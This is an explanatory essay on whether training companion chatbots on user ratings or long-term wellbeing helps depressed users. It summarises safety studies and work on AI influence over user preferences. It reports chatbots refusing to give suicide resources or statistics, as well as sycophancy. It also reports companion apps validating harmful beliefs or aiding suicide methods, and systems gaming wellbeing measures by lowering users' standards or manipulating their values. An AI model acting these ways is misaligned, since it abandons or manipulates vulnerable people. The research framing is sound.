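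A chatbot can also fail by being too careful. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2025. ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, and Gemini refused to give even national statistics. This caution could spare a company a lot of bad publicity, but a person who asked for help would not get any.

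Newer models are not reliably safer than older ones. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. On test prompts about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time. Its rate was higher on eating disorders, at 8.4%, but still much lower than the GPT-5 models' rates.

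Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran a larger test on more recent chatbots between May and July 2026. They used a language model to play six characters, including a teenage girl, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. The model played each character in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The chatbots included four general models and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. Character.AI lets users choose a persona, so the researchers tested it as a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. Counting each persona as a separate chatbot, each chatbot had ten conversations of twenty turns with each version of each character, for 960 conversations in all.

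Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, minimising her distress, validating a harmful belief or standing in for professional care. A reply could have several labels. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-5.4 found at least five instances.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
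| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The large gap between the best and the worst models suggests that much of the harm is avoidable. Even so, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did something harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations. GPT-5.5 did better when the danger was more explicit. Its rate in the table fell from 23.3% with characters who had no plan to 10.0% with those who had one, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%.

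Whether a chatbot recognised that someone was at risk did not reliably predict how it would treat them. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but in nearly as many conversations it behaved harmfully at least five times.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The users were again simulated, and the judge came from the same company as one of the better performers. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't verify the judge's labels on the conversations. Liao and colleagues also say that their data can't show whether the failures come from training, from instructions given to the model or from the design of the product, so the companion apps' poor results don't establish that training on approval was the cause.

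### Three replies to Ruth

Most of this evidence concerns people in more immediate danger than Ruth. She tells the app that she is worthless, and she might give a high rating to any of three bad replies, though the evidence differs for each. The app could soothe her without helping, agree with her contempt for herself, or tell her that feeling this way is normal for someone like her.

**Soothing.** Here the app listens kindly every evening and Ruth goes to bed feeling a little better, but nothing else changes. Liao and colleagues found something close to this in the companion apps. With characters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the apps gave about seven replies per conversation that showed non-judgemental listening, around 60% of the general models' average. But they hardly ever told anyone where to get help, with coverage of crisis referral at 5.4%, against 82.9% for the general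 models.

The apps also took the place of professional care more often when characters had a plan. The judge counted this nearly 6 times per conversation with those characters and about 2 times with characters who had no plan, the largest rise for any single behaviour. This was also one of the items the experts disagreed on, and two of the six didn't accept its original definition. A lonely person without a therapist might reasonably say that a chatbot isn't replacing one.

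None of this shows whether soothing people leaves them as depressed as they were before. To find out, researchers have to return to the same people later. In follow-up work of this kind cited by Anderson and colleagues, people readily took an AI's personal advice, but their wellbeing did not improve.

If Ruth gives good ratings to replies that confirm her low opinion of herself, the experiment by Williams and colleagues gives a clear reason to expect more of them. But she might not rate them well. Some people who despise themselves may find agreement honest and praise insulting, while others may long for praise. Cheng and colleagues mention that a model can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user, as when someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that he did what was right for him. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore tell Ruth that she is wonderful or that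 she is right to be disgusted with herself, depending on which she rewarded.

OpenAI said its withdrawn update validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions, which suggests that this kind of agreement can happen in a real product, but the company gave no rates. Liao and colleagues found that companion apps validated harmful beliefs an average of 1.9 times per conversation with characters who had no plan and 2.7 times with those who had one. A harmful belief could be that nothing will ever improve, which is different from self-contempt. They counted shaming separately, but a chatbot that shames someone unprompted isn't agreeing with her. Neither their figures nor those of Williams and colleagues show how often a chatbot endorses the self-contempt of a person who isn't suicidal.

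**Telling Ruth that she is fine** is reclassification, and it would be the most useful of the three for keeping scores high over time, because she would eventually stop regarding her state as a problem. In the therapy setting of Williams and colleagues, the trained model stopped mentioning the bad consequences of people's habits and encouraged the habits instead. One of the topics was social isolation, which is the closest their experiment comes to depression, so the model presumably told some withdrawn users that staying away from people was a good idea.

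In the test by Liao and colleagues, companion apps sometimes glorified suicide or treated it as normal. The judge found that they did this, encouraged the character to act, or helped with a method in 170 of the 240 conversations with characters who had a plan. These results are appalling, but they concern suicide. Calling chronic misery normal is a milder failure that a reviewer could more easily overlook.

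Both tests looked at what a chatbot wrote, and neither involved real people whom it could persuade. Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing persuasion, since eight turns of conversation changed how real people judged their own conduct. But they measured this immediately afterwards, and in people who were being told that they had behaved well. Their experiment wasn't designed to test whether months of similar conversation could persuade a depressed person that her depression is acceptable.

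Ruth's nightly rating would not distinguish the three replies, because she might enter 8 after any of them. Someone reading the transcripts could tell them apart fairly easily if told to look for all three, but a reviewer who checked only for kindness would pass the first and the third.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots also seem to do some people good. Moore and colleagues describe Heinz and colleagues' randomised trial of a chatbot called Therabot. People with one of a few common mental health conditions used it for four weeks, and their symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because the researchers compared people who had the chatbot with similar people who didn't.

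The trial has limits. Heinz and colleagues excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model checked for signs of crisis, and clinicians read all of Therabot's messages so they could correct mistakes. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under much closer supervision than most apps provide. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because almost any regular attention might help a bit.

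Therabot also learned from mental health conversations that its developers had selected, so its success is weak evidence about chatbots trained on users' ratings. If anything, it suggests that a developer who wants to treat depression should choose the training examples carefully instead of relying on users' approval to select them.

Survey results are mixed but partly encouraging. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who use language models and have a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used the models for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% reported incorrect, dismissive or offensive replies. In another survey of more than a thousand Replika users, some said the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

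A user's statement that a chatbot helped her is a form of approval, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a thumbs-up. But it would be wrong to dismiss someone who says an app kept her alive, because that is much more important than whether she enjoyed a conversation. Replika's poor results in the test by Liao and colleagues don't contradict her report, since an app can help some people and endanger others, and the company may have changed the product in between.

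*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By December 2025 about 850 million people were using it each week, so if the share stayed the same, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

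OpenAI also published figures on how often GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5 gave the replies it wanted in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The later models did considerably better in long conversations, where models' replies tend to get worse. But OpenAI gave some of these results only as charts or relative changes, which makes them hard for outsiders to use. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

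A company can count explicit signs of suicidal planning because they are fairly easy to recognise. Ruth has never mentioned suicide, so OpenAI's 0.15% figure would not include anyone like her, even if she spent many evenings telling ChatGPT that she was worthless.

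## Would training on long-term wellbeing solve the problem?

If a company can't tell from Ruth's nightly rating whether its replies help her, it could ask her again in six months. Anderson and colleagues, who blame much of the problem on training with immediate ratings, propose something like this. They want companies that provide language models to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary chatbot would remain for tasks like coding and summarising.

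Anderson and colleagues use "wellbeing" in a broad, non-clinical sense. They think a conversation serves someone's wellbeing if it helps her life go better later, whether or not she enjoyed it. They would reward later effects such as less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Relief from depression isn't on their list, though it would probably improve several of the outcomes that are.

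### Three ways to reward a later effect

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the chatbot says the other person is probably just busy. Any one of these replies may be sensible, but weeks of them can keep the user from facing the facts, and rating each reply separately would not penalise this pattern.

Delayed outcomes are hard to learn from, which complicates the obvious remedy of rewarding the chatbot for how things turn out. Suppose the app sends Ruth ten replies every evening for six months, and she then fills in one questionnaire. That gives one score for judging about 1,800 replies. In the meantime, her sister has come to stay, she has changed jobs and the evenings have got lighter, any of which may have affected the score. Anderson and colleagues point out that this credit-assignment problem gets worse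 as the delay grows, and describe three signals that might help, which differ widely in cost.

The cheapest way to train for long-term wellbeing is to score single replies for features that psychologists have linked to it. A grader could check whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to consider another person's perspective, and offers sympathy without endorsing everything she says. The company gets a score for every reply immediately. But someone still has to show that replies with these features leave people better off, and until then the features are one more proxy. A chatbot could learn to ask "How might your sister see it?" in every conversation simply because the question earns points.

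A more expensive option is a second model that reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out. Suppose it predicts 5 out of 10 before a reply and 6 after it. That reply gets a bonus of 1. If the next reply lowers the prediction to 4, that reply gets a penalty of 2. Anderson and colleagues refer to an established method, potential-based shaping, which arranges such bonuses so that they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. They acknowledge that this helps divide the credit for an outcome between replies, but that somebody still has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The company also has to keep collecting real outcomes, because a chatbot trained on the predictions alone would learn whatever raised the predictions, whether or not real outcomes improved.

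The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations, because the company must follow up with users to get the labels. Training would favour conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity over those that ended with users wishing they had seen the truth sooner. This removes the need to work out which reply made the difference, but comparisons between different people can mislead. One user may feel clearer than another because he was never depressed.

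### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gives some idea of what such follow-ups would find. In July 2025 the researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population. They randomly assigned each person to a twenty-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o. Eight versions advised people on a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, for comparison, talked to them about their hobbies. About 95% of the participants returned for a second round of questions two to three weeks later.

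Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% had followed it. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

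Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, work and social life into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's change in score was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15), so talking about a problem left people slightly worse off than talking about a hobby. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 in favour of hobbies to 0.04 in favour of advice. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so even the initial difference is small.

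Training on wellbeing measured straight after the conversation would therefore teach a model to steer people towards their hobbies, or Ruth towards her cat. The follow-up would give it almost nothing to learn from. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups takes about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each. A difference of 0.1 needs about 1,600 people per group, and a difference of 0.02 needs 40,000. Two styles of advice would often differ less in their effect on wellbeing than advice and small talk do, and two single replies would differ even less.

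The trial also shows how a reasonable follow-up question can mislead. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it rated this about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was the same in the hobby group, so it doesn't show that the content of the advice mattered. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

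These results don't show that advice from a chatbot is useless. The trial compared advice with small talk and had no group that went without a conversation. Each person had one conversation with one model, and a filter replaced any reply it flagged as harmful. The researchers didn't recruit people for being depressed. About 6–8% of each group crossed the usual threshold on a two-question depression scale or a similar one for anxiety, whatever they had talked about. The depression scale doesn't measure self-regard, so it could easily have missed a change in somebody like Ruth.

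Regular use may have larger effects. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots. By the end, people with the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that measured success by return visits would have rated the more sycophantic chatbots as better, which is a fair argument for asking users about their lives outside the conversation.

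### A longer list

Ruan and colleagues would ask about a great deal more of it. They propose measuring flourishing, meaning how far all aspects of a person's life are good, along six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They define the "return on flourishing" of a policy or an AI system as the change in flourishing divided by the resources it used. They also suggest that an AI system's objective could take the form

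R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. On its own this equation would allow one thing to outweigh another in the familiar way. With equal weights of 0.5, a change that adds 5 to engagement and takes 3 from flourishing raises R by 1.

They therefore add rules that a good total can't override. Under these rules, nobody should expand the use of a system if any dimension falls below an agreed threshold, or if any substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. They also discuss the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of chatbots' replies, which has a milder safeguard. It combines its scores with a geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. Scores of 9, 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 6.3 but a geometric mean of 4.3, which is lower than the geometric mean of three scores of 5.

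These rules protect only what is on the list. Ruth's opinion of herself would come under emotional wellbeing, where the suggested indicators include happiness, life satisfaction, stress and symptoms of depression, but none measures self-regard directly. Averaging the indicators for that dimension could hide her low opinion of herself before any threshold applied. Ruan and colleagues haven't tested the framework in a trial, and they say it is not a ready-made reward function for AI.

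In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) share the general aim and would apply it to every stage of building a model, starting with the choice of training texts. They define positive alignment as developing AI that stays safe and actively supports flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means for them. Like Anderson and colleagues, they want studies that follow people over time, and they want these to show whether a chatbot helps people grow or makes them dependent on it. Because such studies are slow, they also look for early signs, such as whether someone feels more capable and more connected to others. More concretely, they suggest that a system succeeds if it helps a person do something while teaching her to do it without help. For Ruth, that could mean ringing her sister next time without talking to the app first.

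Anderson and colleagues' proposal is the narrowest of the three and the easiest to try, since one company could build one mode. But all three need numbers that stand for wellbeing, and training would optimise a chatbot for those numbers as strongly as it now does for thumbs-up ratings.

### Picking the winner picks the error

Any measure can be written as

measured wellbeing = true wellbeing + error.

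Suppose a company tries nine styles of conversation. Each truly benefits people by 1, 2 or 3 points, the wellbeing measure errs by −1, 0 or +1, and every combination occurs once. The company keeps the three styles with the highest scores. Their true benefits are 3, 3 and 2, and their errors are +1, 0 and +1, so they score 4, 3 and 3. Their average true benefit is 2.7, better than the average of 2 expected from choosing at random. But the average error has risen from 0 to 0.7, because positive errors raise a style's score and make it more likely to be kept.

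The measure works for these nine styles. Suppose we add a tenth, which truly benefits people by 1 point but also lowers their standards, so that their answers come out 5 points too high. It scores 6 and easily beats the other nine, although none of them benefits people less.

Whether this happens depends on how often the true benefit and the error in a score take extreme values, which statisticians call the weight of the tail. Adult heights have a thin tail because nobody is three times as tall as the average, while incomes have a heavy one because some people earn thousands of times the average. An extremely high score usually comes from a very helpful style if benefits have the heavier tail, and from a very large error if errors do.

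*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to distinguish three outcomes of increasingly optimising a proxy. When the true goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, further optimisation stays useful (benign Goodhart). As the error's tail gets heavier, the link between score and goal fades until more optimisation achieves nothing (weak Goodhart). In the worst case, the link turns negative and people become worse off as the score rises (strong Goodhart).

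Harder optimisation is riskier partly because the system tries more things. If one style in a thousand lowers people's standards, a company that tries ten styles has about a 1% chance of finding one. A system that tries five thousand has a more than 99% chance, and it will keep using any it finds.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing true wellbeing, and anyone who could write that down wouldn't need a proxy. They conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise, for instance by stopping training early. They also think that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction that the measure leaves out. This last claim is weaker than the rest, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and are extended to real chatbots only by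 informal argument. A score from 0 to 10 also doesn't have an endless tail, so the mathematics shows what could go wrong with the companion app but doesn't predict that it will.

Long-term wellbeing scores can still rise because people's lives improve or because their answers shift, and the evidence on which effect can be larger is mixed. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, any effect of the advice was too small to detect after a few weeks, while Deaton found that asking about politics first could move people's ratings of their lives by 0.6 of a rung. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an app could change people's answers more easily than their lives. However, recovering from depression can change almost everything about someone's life, so a few real benefits may be very large.

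### Regret falls when standards fall

Later regret seems harder to game than a nightly rating, because an app can't reduce it just by being pleasant at bedtime, but an app can still reduce it by lowering the standards people regret not meeting. Suppose Ruth thinks she ought to see friends four times a month but sees them once, and we treat her regret, very crudely, as the shortfall of 3. If the app helps her go out twice more each month, the shortfall drops to 1. If it persuades her that once a month is plenty for someone like her, the shortfall drops to 0, so training on regret would favour persuading her.

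Self-loathing can also distort regret in the other direction. Ruth might go to a party at the app's suggestion, enjoy it, and then spend the next week certain she had bored everyone. Her regret would count against the advice, even though it was good. If she had stayed at home because she thought she didn't deserve to go, she might have had no regrets.

Some of the other outcomes that Anderson and colleagues mention are harder to fake than others. Clarity is no safer than regret, since Ruth could become very clear in her belief that she is worthless. She could make better progress towards her goals by giving up the difficult ones. More accurate beliefs would be harder to fake, because whether her colleagues want to see her doesn't depend on what she expects from life, but they might not end her self-loathing.

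A longer horizon deals with some bad replies. If the app soothes Ruth every evening and nothing else changes, a questionnaire six months later should show it. Agreeing with her contempt for herself would probably show up too, if it left her feeling worse. Telling her that she is fine as she is might not show up, because by then she may believe it.

In this last case, long-term training could make matters worse. A chatbot trained only on ratings of single replies gets no credit for a change in Ruth's standards that doesn't improve her answers until summer, but training on those summer answers would reward it for changing her standards slowly. The proposal needs better credit assignment to work at all, but that would also make this kind of influence easier to learn.

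### Several measures, and some kept back

Averaging several measures reduces unrelated random errors, but not an error that all the measures share. If four measures have unrelated random errors, each with a standard deviation of 2, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 1. But if Ruth's standards have dropped, she may answer questions about her satisfaction, regrets, friendships and progress all two points too high, and the average will also be two points too high.

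The measures therefore need to go wrong for different reasons. A company could combine Ruth's own answers with how often she sees people, whether she now does things without the app's help, and a clinician's assessment based on an interview with her. An app that lowered her standards would improve her answers but not her social life. Each measure also has faults. An app could nag her into accepting invitations that she hates, and Ruan and colleagues point out that heavier use of support services may mean either that people are doing worse or that help has become easier to get. Several measures are still harder to fake than one, as Frey and Gallus argued about national indexes.

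A company can also keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. Suppose the clinicians' rating is that measure, and over four rounds of training it goes 6, 6.5, 6.5, 6 while the app's target score goes 6, 7, 8, 9. The company should go back to the second round, the last time both scores rose. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The check doesn't refute that, but it gives the company a chance of noticing when it has passed that point.

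A withheld measure becomes a weaker check each time the company uses it to choose between versions of the app, because it becomes part of the target. Suppose the company trains fifty equally good versions and releases the one that scores best on the withheld measure. If random errors in that measure have a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner will look about 0.22 better than it really is, more than twice the largest difference that Luettgau and colleagues found between advice and small talk. To learn how good the winner is, the company would need a new measure, or at least a new group of people. And if a withheld questionnaire depends on Ruth's standards, its scores will rise along with those on the questionnaire used in training, however carefully the company withholds it.

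### Can anyone collect the answers?

Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. Follow-up answers may be few, biased and specific to one kind of problem, and a company that wanted more of them might start watching its users. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and say that any system must protect privacy by design, collecting as little data as possible and only from people who have agreed to give it. They add that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which may also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody checks those effects.

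This is a good reply to anyone who thinks present practice is neutral, but it doesn't show that the answers would be good enough to train on. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but they paid them £18 an hour for the second session. Far fewer people would answer an unpaid questionnaire from an app after six months, and those who were depressed would probably be even less likely to answer. Privacy is also a bigger problem for depression than for most subjects. To learn which conversations help, the company has to connect what Ruth said about herself in January with how she was in July, and few people would want a record like that to leak.

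Some would avoid these difficulties by leaving the training alone and changing the product, for instance by adding a button that asks the chatbot to be more critical. Anderson and colleagues agree that such features help, but expect the model's learned tendency to seek approval to keep working against them. OpenAI changed its model's instructions overnight but still had to bring back the earlier version, which gives their view some support.

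Follow-ups are much more practical for testing a chatbot than for training one. A test needs a few thousand volunteers for a limited time, whereas training needs a steady supply of labelled conversations from people who may not want to keep answering. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the answers for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. They recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. For people like Ruth, researchers would also have to ask what users think of themselves, and include those who had stopped using the app as well as those who had stayed.

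## How could such a system be made to respect a person's autonomy?

A follow-up after six months would record what Ruth thinks of her life, but the app would have been talking to her throughout. Better questionnaires can't settle whether it was entitled to change her mind. A person is autonomous when she governs her life by her own values and decisions, so respecting autonomy normally means helping people with what they value and leaving the values to them. But Ruth thinks she is worth almost nothing, and a system that serves the values she has now may preserve her self-loathing. If the system is allowed to change them, it could do so as a good therapist would or as a manipulator would, and she might approve afterwards in either case.

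### January's Ruth and December's Ruth

Suppose the app can spend the year in one of three ways. It can leave Ruth's opinion of herself alone and help only with shopping lists and train times. It can challenge her, by asking what she has actually done wrong and whether she would judge a friend so harshly, and by encouraging her to ring her sister. Or it can lower her expectations, by telling her every evening that most people are lonely and that someone like her is best off at home.

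The table gives invented ratings from 0 to 10. Ruth rates the year ahead in January, each quarter as she lives through it, and the whole year looking back in December.

| What the app does | January's rating | Quarterly ratings | December's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her opinion alone | 5 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 5 |
| Challenges her | 2 | 2 + 4 + 7 + 9 = 22 | 9 |
| Shrinks her expectations | 4 | 4 + 7 + 9 + 9 = 29 | 9 |

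If the app follows Ruth's preferences in January, it won't try to change her opinion of herself. She expects the challenge to be embarrassing and thinks the effort would be wasted on her. She even prefers the bad one of the two courses that would change her, because it takes less effort and fits what she already believes.

If the app is allowed to change Ruth's values and adds up her ratings as they come in, it lowers her expectations, because that pleases her soonest. Waiting for her approval at the end of the year doesn't help much, because in December she would sincerely rate either course 9. Yet after the challenge she sees her friends and thinks about as well of herself as she does of them, whereas after having her expectations lowered she sees nobody and doesn't mind. A system that broke the tie by choosing the easier course would probably lower her expectations, since that takes only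 talk.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes both halves of this difficulty. In one example, developers learn what a user called Charlie currently values and train a therapy chatbot to serve those values over long conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more of that than nagging her about vegetables, so she ends up truly satisfied but eating badly.

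### Eight rules and their flaws

Developers usually train a system on one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score for a whole course of action is then

total = sum over every step of R_θ(what the system does, and what follows from it),

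and someone has to decide whose θ to use. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every state the person could reach. Ruth's situation is ambiguous, because January's Ruth would leave her opinion of herself alone and a recovered Ruth would be glad of the challenge.

Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows him one anyway, he scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. After two rounds the total is 0 and after three it is 100, so a system that adds up his scores over more than two rounds will convert him. Judging every round by Bob's original values prevents this if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist and then happens to lose interest, the system scores highest by drawing him back in. Carroll and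 colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Ruth began to think better of herself in March, perhaps because of a kind new colleague, an app that used her January values could score highest by talking her out of it.

They compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | The system may gain by making her easier to please |
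| Final reward | The person's, at the end | Any influence will do if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's, at the start | It can lock her into old values, or make her miserable by her new ones |
| Natural shifts | That of the person she would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping her values to improve beyond their natural course, and may still influence them badly |
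| Constrained real-time reward | The person's, at each moment, provided her values develop as they would have without the system | Inaction may be the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person's, about the next step only | Some influence works in a single step, and the system becomes less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one state which designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the state, and the system may still push her away from it |
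| ParetoUD | That of every state she could be in | Inaction may again be the only option left |

Shortening the system's planning, as the myopic rule does, discourages one kind of influence but encourages another. Suppose that shrinking Ruth's expectations loses the app 12 points of approval in awkward conversations, then brings in an extra point a week. An app that plans a week ahead has no reason to start, while one that counts the next 26 weeks gains 14 points. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple class of cases, that if changing someone permanently raises the long-run average reward, a system with a long enough horizon will do it. Clickbait, by contrast, brings immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

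If Ruth were in a passing episode of depression, it would work quite well to have the app follow the values she would have held if she had never used it. Many episodes end without treatment, so those would be the values of a woman who had recovered. This standard does nothing for someone who has thought badly of herself since she was nine and would have gone on doing so without the app.

Carroll and colleagues designed the last rule in the table, ParetoUD, to be safer than the others. It permits only "unambiguously desirable" conduct, which the person would rate at least as highly as inaction whichever state she was in:

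expected total under R_θ if the system acts ≥ expected total under R_θ if it does nothing, for every θ.

Among the options that pass, the system picks one it can't improve for any version of Ruth without making things worse for another. If we treat leaving her opinion alone as inaction, January's Ruth rates inaction at 5 and the other two courses at 2 and 4, so the rule blocks both the manipulation and the help. Her self-loathing can therefore stop the system from helping her, except in uncontroversial ways that every version of her might welcome, such as a reminder to go to bed.

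These proofs show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples and assume that the system knows exactly how a person's values change, which nobody knows about Ruth. They think this assumption strengthens their case, since the problem remains even with perfect information. They are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

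People do this partly by looking at more than the scores. Carroll and colleagues note that in an example like Bob's, changing only the story around the numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If Bob were depressed and the unwelcome suggestions led to his recovery, −100 followed by +100 would describe a successful treatment. A rule based only on the ratings therefore can't distinguish between the two December Ruths who both answered 9, and would also have to consider how the app changed her.

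### How help differs from manipulation

In January, a therapist would normally ask Ruth whether she wanted to work on her opinion of herself. If she says yes, she has chosen to be challenged, though she will dislike parts of it. She has to consent to a reasonably specific aim, such as judging herself as she would judge a friend, because ticking a box that lets the app "improve her wellbeing" would also allow it to lower her expectations.

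The app should also be able to tell her what it is doing without spoiling the effect. It could say, "When you call yourself worthless, I'm going to ask what you did", and the method would still work, but it could hardly say, "I'm going to keep telling you that most people are lonely so that you'll expect less." An inspector's most useful test is probably to describe each technique the app has learned honestly to a group of users and see whether it still works. Some manipulation would pass this test, just as advertisements still persuade people who know they are being sold something.

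Giving reasons also matters. If the app tells Ruth that her colleagues like her because three of them asked after her, she can check this, and the app would have no such argument if nobody had asked. But reassuring facts don't move the people Hildebrand describes, so an app limited to evidence might not help them. Therapy also involves practice, such as accepting one invitation a week and noticing what happens. Antidepressants don't work by argument, and a doctor who prescribes them to a willing patient isn't manipulating her. It seems better to require reasons for the aim and honesty about the method than to require that every change come about through reasons.

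Ruth should be able to stop using the app and, as far as possible, reverse its effects. Some changes for the better are hard to undo, since someone who has seen that her colleagues like her can't easily forget it. Reversibility mainly guards against Ruth coming to depend on the app. If she has let her friendships lapse by December because the app was easier company, cancelling her subscription won't bring them back. She also needs to be able to refuse without getting guilt-inducing messages or a worse service.

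No single test is enough. Ruth might consent to cruelty because she thinks she deserves it, and an app could openly use reasons to persuade her to give up on her friends, but present only the discouraging ones. Together, the tests still distinguish the two courses that ended in 9. The challenge can pass all of them, while the nightly talk about loneliness fails the openness test and probably the consent test. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be autonomous needs some account like this of which influences make satisfaction non-autonomous.

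Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model can't directly represent people's preferences about how others may influence them. Ruth, for example, can dislike a particular challenge and still want to be someone who gets challenged.

### Decisions made when ill, and when well

To give consent, a person must be able to make the decision, an ability that doctors and lawyers call decision-making capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must presume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and an unwise choice alone doesn't establish that. She lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice.

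The test applies to one decision at a time, so a severely depressed man may be able to decide about his rent but not about his treatment. Depression seldom stops people from understanding what a doctor tells them, but it is more likely to affect their ability to weigh it. The man might accurately repeat that the treatment helps many people, but give this no weight because he is certain that he deserves to feel as he does. A clinician may then conclude that he isn't really using the information. Another patient might say that she has had the same drug twice, hated the side effects and would rather wait. She has weighed the same facts, so she is entitled to refuse.

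Ruth, who goes to work and runs her own life, almost certainly has capacity for most of what the app discusses with her. Self-loathing may distort many of her choices without bringing her near the legal threshold for incapacity. So a designer can't simply make the app obey users who have capacity and control the rest for their own good. A companion app also shouldn't assess capacity itself, because it may see only what a person types late at night, and finding that she lacks capacity would give it an excuse to ignore her.

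When somebody does lack capacity, the Act requires whoever decides for her to act in her best interests, taking into account her past and present wishes and the values that would probably influence her if she could decide. English law therefore requires a human being to consider several moments in a person's life, whereas the initial-reward and final-reward rules each treat one moment as authoritative.

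Someone whose illness comes and goes can help by making a psychiatric advance directive while she is well, setting out how others should treat her when she is ill. She may list drugs that have helped or harmed her, name a friend who should look after the children, or describe the early signs of an episode. Some people also ask doctors to treat them even if they object at the time. This is often called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said while the Sirens sang. Directives are more binding in some countries than in others. In England and Wales, doctors can override many advance refusals of psychiatric treatment when they detain a patient under mental health law.

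Alice's request for healthy food was a small Ulysses contract, since she asked the assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she asks for a burger in June, she isn't ill and has presumably just changed her mind, so the assistant should remind her of what she said and then order the burger. The assistant has more reason to follow an earlier instruction when something has impaired the person's later judgement, as a severe episode of depression may.

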